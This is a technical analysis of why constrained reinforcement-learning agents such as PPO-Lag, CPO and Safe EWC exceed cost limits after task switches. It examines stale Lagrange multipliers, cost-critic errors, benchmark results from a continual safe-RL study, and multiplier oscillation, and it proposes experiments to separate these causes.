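The published values of λ* give a rough idea of the answer. In a repeating cycle of Circle, Goal and Button with a limit of 25, λ* rises by 3.53 in total before falling back. With the plain update at α = 0.1, carrying λ over between tasks would add about 35 units of net violation during those rises in every cycle. Storing an accurate value for each task could prevent this. In a cycle of the four speed-limit tasks, ordered by rising λ*, carry-over would add about 6 units, and an error of 0.2 in each stored value could cancel most of the benefit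 of storing them.

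## Is a stale multiplier the cause of the burst?

Choosing a better multiplier at a switch prevents violations only if the old multiplier would have caused them. Some agents that store no multiplier also exceed their limit after a switch, so a stale λ cannot explain every violation burst. It may still explain part of the burst in PPO-Lag, but the main study of PPO-Lag at task switches does not report λ.

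### Three possible causes

A stale multiplier is one that suited the old task and is too low for the new one. For instance, when m switches from 2 to 5, a stale multiplier lets cost rise gradually from the limit. Starting λ at 4 prevents the burst.

The old policy may also be unsafe on the new task, as when the delivery robot's brakes wear out. A correct λ then removes only part of the violation. In the earlier example where cost starts one unit above the limit, the gross violation is about 64 with λ at its correct value of 4 and about 101 with λ carried over at 1, so the wrong multiplier accounts for roughly a third of the violation.

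Tomashevskiy bounds the probability of a violation after a change, assuming that the dynamics and the cost vary smoothly with the conditions. The new probability is at most the old probability plus a constant times the size of the change. If the old probability is 2%, the constant is 0.1 and the change has size 0.5, the new probability is at most 7%. A large change raises this limit but isn't necessarily dangerous. If traffic suddenly thins out, for example, the change is large but may make violations less likely.

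The remaining possible cause is the cost critic, which has learned to predict future cost on the old task. Girstl and colleagues point out that such predictions depend on both the dynamics and the cost function, so a new cost function requires retraining even if the dynamics stay the same. λ responds to measured cost rather than to these predictions, so it can be correct while the critic's errors lead the policy to avoid the wrong actions.

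Suppose the critic's cost gradient is half its true size for the first 20 updates and accurate afterwards. Even if λ starts at 4, cost rises to 0.35 above the limit, and the gross violation is about 26. If the critic never improves, λ has to reach 8 to have the effect that 4 would have with an accurate critic. The gross violation is then about 78, and cost peaks after 62 updates. With a stale multiplier and an accurate critic, the gross violation is 76 and cost peaks after 45 updates, so the cost curve alone may not be enough to distinguish a stale multiplier from an inaccurate critic.

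| Cause | Cost in the first episodes | Cost after that | If λ starts at its new optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale multiplier | At the limit | Rises as the policy learns the new task | No burst |
| Unsafe old policy | Already above the limit | Falls once the policy adapts | Smaller burst |
| Inaccurate cost critic | At the limit | Rises until the critic improves or λ makes up for it | Burst remains, possibly smaller |

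### Damaged robots and a coffee mug

Coursey and colleagues published the closest evidence in April 2026. They trained eight algorithms on three sequences of tasks, with five random seeds each, and told the agents when the task changed.

Damaged HalfCheetah Velocity has eight phases of one million timesteps each. In four of them, the two-legged running robot is missing its back or front leg. The agent incurs a cost of 1 for each timestep in which the robot moves faster than 3.21 metres per second. Damaged Ant Velocity follows the same schedule with a four-legged robot that loses two legs at a time and has a speed limit of 2.62 metres per second. The damage had to be this drastic to make the tasks different enough. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2025) found that an agent could learn one policy that solved every task when only mass or friction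 changed.

In Safe Continual World, the robot arm goes through the faucet, button and drawer tasks twice, with two million timesteps per phase. The cost at each timestep is the tilt of the coffee mug in degrees, so a mug lying on its side adds 90. On all three benchmarks, the constrained algorithms had a cost limit of 25.

PPO-Lag, CPO, and CPPO-PID (PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier) are the three algorithms that enforce a cost limit. Plain PPO ignores cost. PPO+EWC adds elastic weight consolidation, which estimates how much each neural network weight mattered on earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones. Experience Replay mixes old and new experience in equal parts.

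Coursey and colleagues designed the other two. Safe EWC is PPO+EWC trained on the reward minus 5 times the cost. CF-EWC uses the unmodified reward but protects weights less if they mattered mainly in high-cost timesteps.

| Algorithm | HalfCheetah: total cost | Ant: total cost | Continual World: total cost | Continual World: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7,368 | 9,181 | 112,210 | 89% |
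| PPO+EWC | 6,423 | 11,062 | 130,253 | 88% |
| CF-EWC | 6,294 | 11,209 | 126,259 | 79% |
| Experience Replay | 667 | – | – | – |
| PPO-Lag | 831 | 1,010 | 55,758 | 12% |
| CPPO-PID | 577 | 801 | 18,057 | 1% |
| CPO | 496 | 886 | 68,818 | 85% |
| Safe EWC | 393 | 312 | 25,014 | 14% |

Safe EWC had the lowest cost on both running robots, and on Ant its final reward (2,690) was about the same as those of the three algorithms with a limit (2,676 to 2,709). On HalfCheetah, Experience Replay's cost was low because it barely learned to run, and on the other benchmarks it ran out of memory. CPPO-PID had the lowest cost in Safe Continual World but completed only 1% of the tasks, so its cost may be low because the arm rarely reached for objects such as the faucet and had little chance to knock over the mug.

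The totals are hard to compare with the limit. Coursey and colleagues define total cost as the sum of costs over all timesteps on a task, divided by the number of visits to that task. With the standard 1,000-step episodes, an agent exactly at the limit would accumulate a cost of 25,000 per visit on HalfCheetah. Plain PPO's total on the intact robot is 20,007, which would be within the limit. However, its final reward implies an average speed of at least 3.9 metres per second.

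Perhaps each total is instead the sum of one average episode cost per training round. If a round lasted 20,000 timesteps, as in the experiments of Spoor and colleagues, the limit would correspond to a total of 1,250 per visit. PPO-Lag's total of 1,611 on the intact robot would then mean an average of about 32 per episode, compared with 21 for CPPO-PID and 17 for CPO. These averages are much more plausible, but the paper does not describe such a calculation.

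The mug's limit also seems stricter than intended. Coursey and colleagues chose 25 because a tilt of 25 degrees should be acceptable, but the constraint applies to the cost of an entire episode. A mug that lies flat for half of a 500-step episode costs 22,500. An agent that let this happen once in 900 episodes and never otherwise tilted the mug would average exactly 25 per episode. If the limit was practically unattainable, λ would have kept rising for most of training and been very high by the later switches, which may be why PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID completed so few tasks.

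The tuning also favoured PPO+EWC and Safe EWC. Coursey and colleagues tuned the constrained algorithms on the first task only. They tuned PPO+EWC on the first two tasks, including its performance when it returned to the first, and Safe EWC uses the same settings. PPO-Lag's multiplier learning rate (0.034 on HalfCheetah) was therefore chosen for a single task and may be too low for frequent switches.

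### Violations without a stored multiplier

Coursey and colleagues report that all methods violated the constraint more at the start of a task, even though the constraint never changed. They are describing a plot of PPO+EWC, Safe EWC and CPO, none of which carries an adaptive multiplier from one task to the next.

PPO+EWC has no penalty on cost, so nothing in its objective discouraged violations on any task. Safe EWC is more informative because its fixed penalty was probably high enough on every running task. On the intact HalfCheetah, PPO ran faster than Safe EWC and earned about 1.4 more reward per timestep. Safe EWC's penalty for breaking the speed limit is 5 per timestep, so speeding was never worthwhile. If Safe EWC still violated the limit more at the start of a task, a low penalty is unlikely to be the cause.

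CPO's behaviour is the strongest evidence that a stale λ is not the only cause. At each update, CPO looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward that stays close to the old policy and keeps the measured cost plus the predicted change in cost within the limit. Solving this problem yields a penalty that CPO uses for the current update and then discards. In their 2025 study, Coursey and colleagues used the CPO implementation in SafePO and quoted the original CPO paper, which says the algorithm "automatically picks penalty coefficients".

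In the one-parameter model with an accurate critic, CPO would have no burst at the switch from m = 2 to m = 5, because the policy starts at the limit and CPO would reject any step that raises cost. If cost instead started one unit above the limit and each update could lower it by at most 0.1, the agent would need ten updates to return to the limit, with a gross violation of 5.5. This recovery is slow because each new policy must stay close to the old one, not because a multiplier has to build up.

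In Safe Continual World, CPO's cost spiked when the task changed from the faucet to the button. It spiked again at the same change later in the sequence, after the agent had spent two million timesteps on the button. Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO forgets the safety constraint when the reward changes. But the agent came from the faucet task both times, so the spikes may have occurred because movements that suit the faucet knock over the mug on the way to the button. An inaccurate cost critic could also have caused them, because CPO uses the critic to predict how each policy update will change the cost.

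The spikes made up only a small part of CPO's total cost. CPO's cost averaged 8,388 per visit on the button task, including the spikes, compared with 106,108 on the faucet task and 91,957 on the drawer task. Eliminating the button spikes entirely would therefore have reduced CPO's total cost by at most 4%.

Safe EWC had no such spikes, but it completed only 14% of the tasks, while CPO completed 85%. Coursey and colleagues suggest that Safe EWC favored safety over performance. Its reward drops by 450 at every timestep that a mug is lying flat, which creates a strong incentive to keep the arm away from the mug. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether Safe EWC retained safe behavior around mugs or avoided working near them.

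In one ablation of Safe EWC, the cost penalty seems to have had no effect on training. The ablation moved the penalty from the reward to the loss function, and total cost on HalfCheetah rose from 393 to 6,423. The paper suggests that the penalty was too weak there. But the ablation's reward, forgetting and cost match those of PPO+EWC to the last digit, including the standard deviations. This would happen if the cost was added to the loss as a constant, which has no gradient and so can't affect the policy.

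### Why λ may still matter in PPO-Lag

CPO's spikes show that a burst can occur without a stale multiplier, but a stale multiplier could still do harm in an agent that has one. PPO-Lag could have the same unsafe policy or inaccurate critic as CPO and then recover more slowly because λ has to rise first.

CPPO-PID's results suggest that the multiplier's update rule matters. On HalfCheetah, it used the same network size, policy learning rate and batch size as PPO-Lag and differed mainly in how it updated λ. On the intact robot, its total cost was 1,075, compared with PPO-Lag's 1,611. With five seeds, this gap is slightly less than two standard errors, so it could be chance. PID control also reduces violations within a single task, and the totals do not show how much of the improvement came just after a switch.

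A stale λ seems most likely when the HalfCheetah gets its front leg back. Without that leg, the robot rarely reaches the speed limit, and PPO-Lag's total cost was only 77 per visit. Under the interpretation of the totals above, this is about 1.5 per episode against a limit of 25. With Adam, a learning rate of 0.034 and 50 updates per visit, λ could fall by roughly 1.7 before the repair. The intact robot might then start with almost no penalty on speed. This repair happens only once, at the end of the sequence. The two earlier repairs restore the back leg, and PPO-Lag's cost without that leg was much higher (803). If the stale multiplier matters, the last repair should produce a larger burst than the earlier ones, unless the agent's extra experience makes up for the lower λ. The published totals cannot show whether the last burst was larger because they average over all visits.

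λ might also explain PPO-Lag's total cost on the button task, which was 121,709, about 28 times that of plain PPO (4,296) and 15 times that of CPO. This seems inconsistent with the paper's remark that the other safe algorithms did not forget safety as drastically as CPO did. The standard deviation was 146,814, so one or two bad runs may account for most of the average. A stale multiplier would be a plausible cause if λ was low in those runs, but if it was high, the policy or the cost critic would be a better explanation.

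Neither the paper nor its appendix says whether PPO-Lag's multiplier, λ, carried over or was reset at a switch. The appendix plots reward, cost and success for each algorithm, but not λ. The released code could show whether λ was reset, but finding out how it moved would require the original logs or new runs. Some libraries record λ without extra work. For example, OmniSafe's PPO-Lag logs it by default.

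### An experiment to separate the causes

One experiment could separate the three causes by starting several copies of an agent from the same saved state. The agent would first train on the old task until cost and λ had settled. Each copy would then continue on the new task with λ carried over, reset to zero, or fixed at the new task's optimal value. Half of the copies would keep the old cost critic, and the other half would start with one refitted to the new task.

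To refit the cost critic, the program would freeze the policy, collect episodes on the new task and train the critic until its prediction error on held-out episodes stopped falling. The program could also use these episodes to measure how unsafe the old policy is before any learning. Every copy should receive a reward critic refitted on the same episodes, so that the copies differ only in their multiplier and cost critic. A separate long run from the same saved state would provide the new λ*.

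The table gives the gross violation that the one-parameter model predicts for the switch from m = 2 to m = 5, with η = 0.01 and α = 0.1. As before, the old critic's cost gradient is half its true size for 20 updates and then accurate. The table also includes a rule that starts λ at 4 and keeps updating it.

| Multiplier on the new task | Policy at the limit, refitted critic | Policy at the limit, old critic | Policy one unit above, refitted critic | Policy one unit above, old critic |
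|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried over at 1 | 76 | 78 | 101 | 113 |
| Reset to zero | 101 | 102 | 121 | 127 |
| Fixed at 4 | 0 | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| Started at 4, then updated | 0 | 26 | 64 | 94 |

When the policy starts at the limit, refitting the critic hardly helps if λ is too low, because a critic error that halves the penalty's effect removes only 0.5 from a penalty of 1, compared with 2 from a penalty of 4. An experimenter who tested the critic only with a carried-over or reset multiplier might therefore wrongly conclude that the critic was accurate.

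Without the extra rule, fixing the multiplier λ could also make it look irrelevant when a better starting value would have prevented more than a third of the violation. If the policy starts one unit above the limit, fixing λ at its correct value leads to almost the same violation (100) as carrying over a value that is far too low (101), because a fixed penalty cannot rise to push cost down faster.

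A real agent's critic may be wrong in other ways, for example by predicting a high cost for safe actions, so the numbers will differ, but the comparisons would still be informative. If starting λ at its new optimal value removed most of the burst with either critic, the stale multiplier would be the main cause. If a burst remained until the critic was refitted, the critic would have caused that part. Any excess in the first episodes, before the policy has changed, must come from the old policy.

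The experiment would take fairly little compute on HalfCheetah. Coursey and colleagues needed four to six hours per seed for eight million timesteps, so a run of one million would take 30 to 45 minutes. Testing four multiplier rules with two critics and ten seeds would require 80 runs, or about 40 to 60 hours on similar hardware. Training the original agents, refitting the critics and measuring λ* would take additional time. The front-leg repair would be a good first switch to test, because λ has probably fallen furthest there.

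## Does a faster multiplier make repeated switches safer?

In the one-parameter model, making the multiplier move faster reduces violations caused by a stale value if each task lasts long enough for the policy and multiplier to settle. But if tasks switch in step with the oscillation of the policy and multiplier, a faster multiplier can cause more violation than a slow one. Most convergence proofs don't cover the fast multipliers that common software uses.

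### Slow in proofs, fast in practice

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, prove that their agent converges if the step-size ratio r = α/η shrinks towards zero during training. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) explains that updating the multiplier more slowly than the policy lets us treat λ as constant when analysing the policy, and the policy as already settled when analysing λ. Panda and Bhatnagar (2023), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic and Constrained Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, update the multiplier more slowly than both the policy and the critic, and trace this type of algorithm to work by Vivek Borkar in 2005. However, *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) lists some proofs that use the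 same step size for both updates.

The proofs also apply poorly to repeated switches because Tessler and colleagues' conditions force both step sizes towards zero. If α were 1/k at update k, and a switch after 1,000 updates raised λ* by 3, it would take more than 3,000 units of net violation to raise the multiplier by the same amount.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that many other guarantees apply only to a mixture of policies. Using the mixture means storing every policy from training and picking one at random, and any single policy may badly violate the constraint. In their test on a two-action problem, the policies of a standard primal-dual method kept oscillating. Their method adds a bonus for random behaviour and can shrink λ slightly at each update, and one version converged on the same problem. The method might also help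 after a switch, but their proof concerns eventual accuracy on a fixed task.

Baelde tabulates the default step sizes in three code libraries as of August 2026:

| Library | Policy | Multiplier | Ratio r |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Starter Agents | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 167 |
| OmniSafe | 0.0003 | 0.035 | 117 |
| SafePO | 0.0003 | 0.035 | 117 |

The effective ratios are lower. Baelde maintains that the multiplier is still faster than the policy, but whether it is depends on how many policy updates each program makes per multiplier update. With plain gradient steps, 117 policy updates per round would reduce OmniSafe's effective ratio to 1.

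A bound by Chen and colleagues shows why the best speed depends on how long a task lasts. It limits how far the best λ found in K updates is from optimal, measured by the value of the Lagrangian. One term, (λ_start − λ*)²/(2αK), shrinks as the step size α increases, while another grows in proportion to α. The α that minimises their sum is proportional to 1/√K, so a task a quarter as long needs twice the step size. However, the bound also includes a term for the policy's failure to keep up with λ, and it doesn't limit gross violation.

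### When switches keep time with the oscillation

Suppose the one-parameter model alternates between m = 4.5 and m = 5.5, so that λ* alternates between 3.5 and 4.5. The table gives the gross violation per two-task cycle once the pattern has become regular, with η = 0.01 and carry-over. As before, the figures are continuous-time approximations.

| Updates per task | α = 0.01 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
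| 100 | 13 | 41 |
| 200 | 60 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 139 | 41 |

The faster multiplier cuts violations by about 70% when tasks last 1,000 updates, but triples them when tasks last 100. At α = 0.1, the policy and multiplier take about 200 updates to complete one oscillation, so with 100-update tasks, every switch pushes cost further in the direction it is already moving. λ eventually swings between 2 and 6, and cost peaks 0.64 above the limit, compared with 0.25 after an isolated switch. With 200-update tasks, each switch opposes what remains of the previous oscillation.

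At α = 0.01, a full oscillation takes about 726 updates. When each task lasts 100 updates, λ stays within 0.07 of 4, and the task ends before cost has moved far. The slow multiplier does well here because one value of λ is a reasonable compromise between the two tasks. The compromise would be worse if the two tasks' optimal multipliers were further apart.

Baelde analyses the same effect for a constraint whose level rises and falls smoothly. The motivating application is online advertising, where an agent bids for advertising space and has to spend a set budget over the day while traffic and competition change. If the level changes slowly, λ follows λ*, and the size of its swing doesn't depend on either step size. The swing is largest when the level changes at about the natural frequency, the rate at which the policy and multiplier oscillate by themselves. It stays bounded, but for r above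 a²/c² the worst case grows roughly in proportion to r. (Here c is the sensitivity of cost to θ, written k earlier.)

In one calculation with a = c = 1, λ* varied over a range of 0.2. At the worst frequency, the range of λ was 0.29 at r = 1, 2.1 at r = 10 and 22 at r = 100. In practice, the projection would cut off much of the largest swing.

### When the cost critic and the measured cost disagree

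A change in dynamics or in the cost function can also alter the sensitivity itself. Let c_P be the sensitivity according to the cost critic, which guides the policy, and c_M the sensitivity of the measured cost, which drives the multiplier. Let θ and λ now stand for distances from their resting values. Baelde tracks an energy:

E = αθ² + ηλ²

Under the two updates, in continuous time, it changes at the rate

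E′ = −2ηαaθ² + 2ηα(c_M − c_P)θλ

The first term acts as friction and always removes energy. If the critic matches the measurement, the second term is zero and oscillations die out as long as the sensitivity stays positive, no matter how quickly or strongly it changes. Step-by-step updates also need a condition on the step sizes, which Baelde's settings meet easily.

If they disagree, the second term can add energy. As the policy and multiplier oscillate, the product θλ alternates in sign at twice their natural frequency. A mismatch that varies at the same rate as θλ can therefore keep the same sign as θλ and add energy continuously. People pump a playground swing in a similar way when they stand and squat twice per swing.

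Let h be the peak difference between c_M and c_P as a fraction of the average sensitivity c. With a natural frequency of ω₀ = c√(ηα), the oscillation grows at a rate of about

hω₀/4 − ηa/2

per update. This is positive when h exceeds 4ζ, where ζ = a/(2c√r). For a = c = 1 and r = 100, the damping ratio ζ is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.2. A correction for step-by-step updates lowers it to 0.18. The critic would reach the threshold if it assumed a constant sensitivity of 1 while the true value varied between about 0.82 and 1.18.

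Baelde compared the corrected formulas with growth rates computed numerically at η = 0.001 and α = 0.1. Rates are in ten-thousandths per update, and a negative rate means the oscillation dies out.

| Variation in critic's sensitivity | Variation in measured sensitivity | Mismatch h | Predicted rate | Computed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −4.50 | −4.50 |
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.76 | −0.75 |
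| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | +0.49 | +0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.30 | +2.99 | +2.96 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | +17.98 | +17.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | −2.28 | −2.27 |

The last two rows show how much agreement matters. The oscillation doubles in size about every 400 updates when only the measured sensitivity varies by 90%, but dies out when both vary together. The close match between the columns confirms the approximations, but it is not evidence about trained agents because both columns describe the same linear model.

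With a faster multiplier, a smaller mismatch is enough to make the oscillation grow. With α held at 0.1, the computed threshold falls from 0.57 at r = 10 to 0.18 at r = 100 and 0.057 at r = 1,000. When r was below about 1, even the largest mismatch Baelde tried did not make the oscillation grow.

A critic that follows the change with a delay can also cause the mismatch. Suppose the true sensitivity in the r = 100 example varies by 40% at the most dangerous frequency. By Baelde's formula for such a lag, the oscillation grows if the critic takes more than about 25 updates to close 63% of its error.

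### Oscillation in a trained agent

Baelde then trained a soft actor-critic agent on the one-step task mentioned earlier. At each step, the agent chooses a number between 0 and 1. A larger number earns more reward but has a higher cost, and the cost per unit rises and falls by a fraction ε. The cost critic learns the average cost because its data, the last 5,000 steps, cover many cycles, but the multiplier responds to the last ten steps, so the mismatch is about ε.

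A run counted as locked if λ developed a large oscillation at half the frequency of the cost changes, as the theory predicts. At r = 100 and ε = 0.4, 29 of 50 runs across five frequencies locked, including all ten at the frequency closest to twice the natural one. At r = 10, none of the ten runs at that frequency locked. With ε = 0.8 and a stricter limit, 9 of 10 runs locked at the predicted frequency at r = 10, and none of 50 locked at r = 1. Baelde wrote down these predictions before looking at the results.

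The table compares the plain agent with two variants at r = 100 and ε = 0.4. The last two columns show results at the frequency where every plain run locked. The plain agent's return was 0.248 when the environment did not change.

| Agent | Locked runs | Return | Amplitude of λ at the frequency of the cost changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain multiplier | 29 of 50 | 0.227 | 0.63 |
| PID control | 2 of 50 | 0.232 | 0.69 |
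| Critic informed of the cycle | 0 of 25 | 0.238 | 0.73 |

PID control prevented most of the locking but recovered only about a quarter of the lost return. It also prevented more locking than the linear theory predicted. The proportional term had doubled the threshold to 0.30, which was still below the mismatch of 0.4, so Baelde expected at least six of the ten PID runs at this frequency to lock, but none did. Baelde attributes this to the projection, which the linear theory leaves out. The changing cost also pushed λ back and forth directly, far enough to reach zero, where the projection limited the oscillation. PID control might therefore offer less protection to an agent whose λ stays well above zero.

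The experiment provides less evidence about safety than about reward. In every condition at r = 100 and ε = 0.4, average cost was below the limit, even when runs locked. This is expected when the projection keeps discarding downward steps, and it doesn't rule out repeated violations. With an amplitude of 0.63, λ climbs by about 1.25 per cycle, which takes roughly 9.5 units of violation at the agent's dual step size of 0.132. That averages about 0.04 per step over a 242-step cycle, against a limit of 0.3. The estimate is rough because λ did not follow a pure sine wave. But λ swung at least as far at this frequency in the other two agents, so preventing the lock may have done little to reduce gross violation.

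### Using one cost estimate for both updates

Baelde mainly recommends using the same cost estimate in both updates. The easier way to do this is to replace measured cost in the multiplier update with the cost critic's prediction. This removes the mismatch without changing either step size, but the limit then applies to predicted cost. If the limit is 25 and the critic predicts 2 too little, the agent settles at a true cost of 27. Baelde notes that the designer can detect a constant error like this by comparing predicted cost with measured cost, and correct it by shifting the target.

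After an abrupt switch, the error would change over time. Suppose the delivery robot's brakes wear out and its bumps double from 4 to 8, while the critic still predicts 4. Making the multiplier respond to the prediction would remove the mismatch, but the multiplier would then not rise to correct the violation until the critic had learned about the worn brakes.

In the experiment, Baelde took a safer approach, giving the agent's cost critic the current position in the cycle and letting the multiplier respond to measured cost as before. For a sequence of tasks, the equivalent would be to tell the critic which task is active. This requires task labels, but the multiplier would still respond to violations that the critic failed to predict.

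### From smooth cycles to abrupt tasks

Baelde's paper is a single-author preprint. Its theory describes small movements around a binding limit. It reduces the policy to one number and assumes the constraint changes periodically or within a band of frequencies. Baelde trained the agent's policy with plain gradient steps on one-step episodes, whereas library agents typically use Adam and much longer episodes. Baelde also offers only a conjecture about why cost oscillations shrank as K_I grew in Stooke and colleagues' sweeps.

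The energy argument still holds when an abrupt switch changes the sensitivity, provided both updates use the new value and the curvature a stays the same. But a switch usually moves the resting point too, so violation bursts can still occur and, as in the alternating example, build on one another.

A mismatch that jumps between −h and +h contains a sine wave at the switching frequency with a peak of about 1.27h. By the first-order formula, this should lower the mismatch threshold at r = 100 from 0.2 to about 0.16. The mismatch also contains a weaker sine wave at three times that frequency, so a task cycle three times as long could cause growth if h exceeded about 0.47. These estimates extend Baelde's formula to a case the paper did not test.

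Growth from a mismatch might also be too slow to matter in short experiments. At Baelde's step sizes, a mismatch of 0.3 takes about 2,300 multiplier updates to double an oscillation, but the eight-million-step sequences of Coursey and colleagues would contain only 400 if each update took 20,000 steps. The effect in the alternating example builds much faster, reaching 87% of its full size by the fourth switch. Irregular timing should weaken both effects. When Baelde spread a mismatch over a wide band of frequencies, the threshold more than tripled.

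To find out whether either effect occurs in practice, an experimenter could alternate two tasks while training PPO-Lag with a plain multiplier update. A preliminary run on one task, with a small change to the cost limit, would show how long a full oscillation takes. In the main runs, a full task cycle would last half as long as the oscillation, equally long or ten times as long. Each cycle length would be tested at several dual step sizes, with and without a task label for the cost critic. Each run should last at least 20 cycles and record λ and gross violation. Further runs with random task lengths but the same average would show whether timing matters.

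If switches reinforce one another as in the alternating example, gross violation should peak when a full task cycle takes as long as one oscillation, and the label should make little difference. If the critic's mismatch is responsible, the peak should come when a cycle takes half an oscillation, λ should complete one swing every two cycles, and the label should remove the effect. If a faster multiplier reduces gross violation at every cycle length, neither effect is strong enough to justify slowing the multiplier down.
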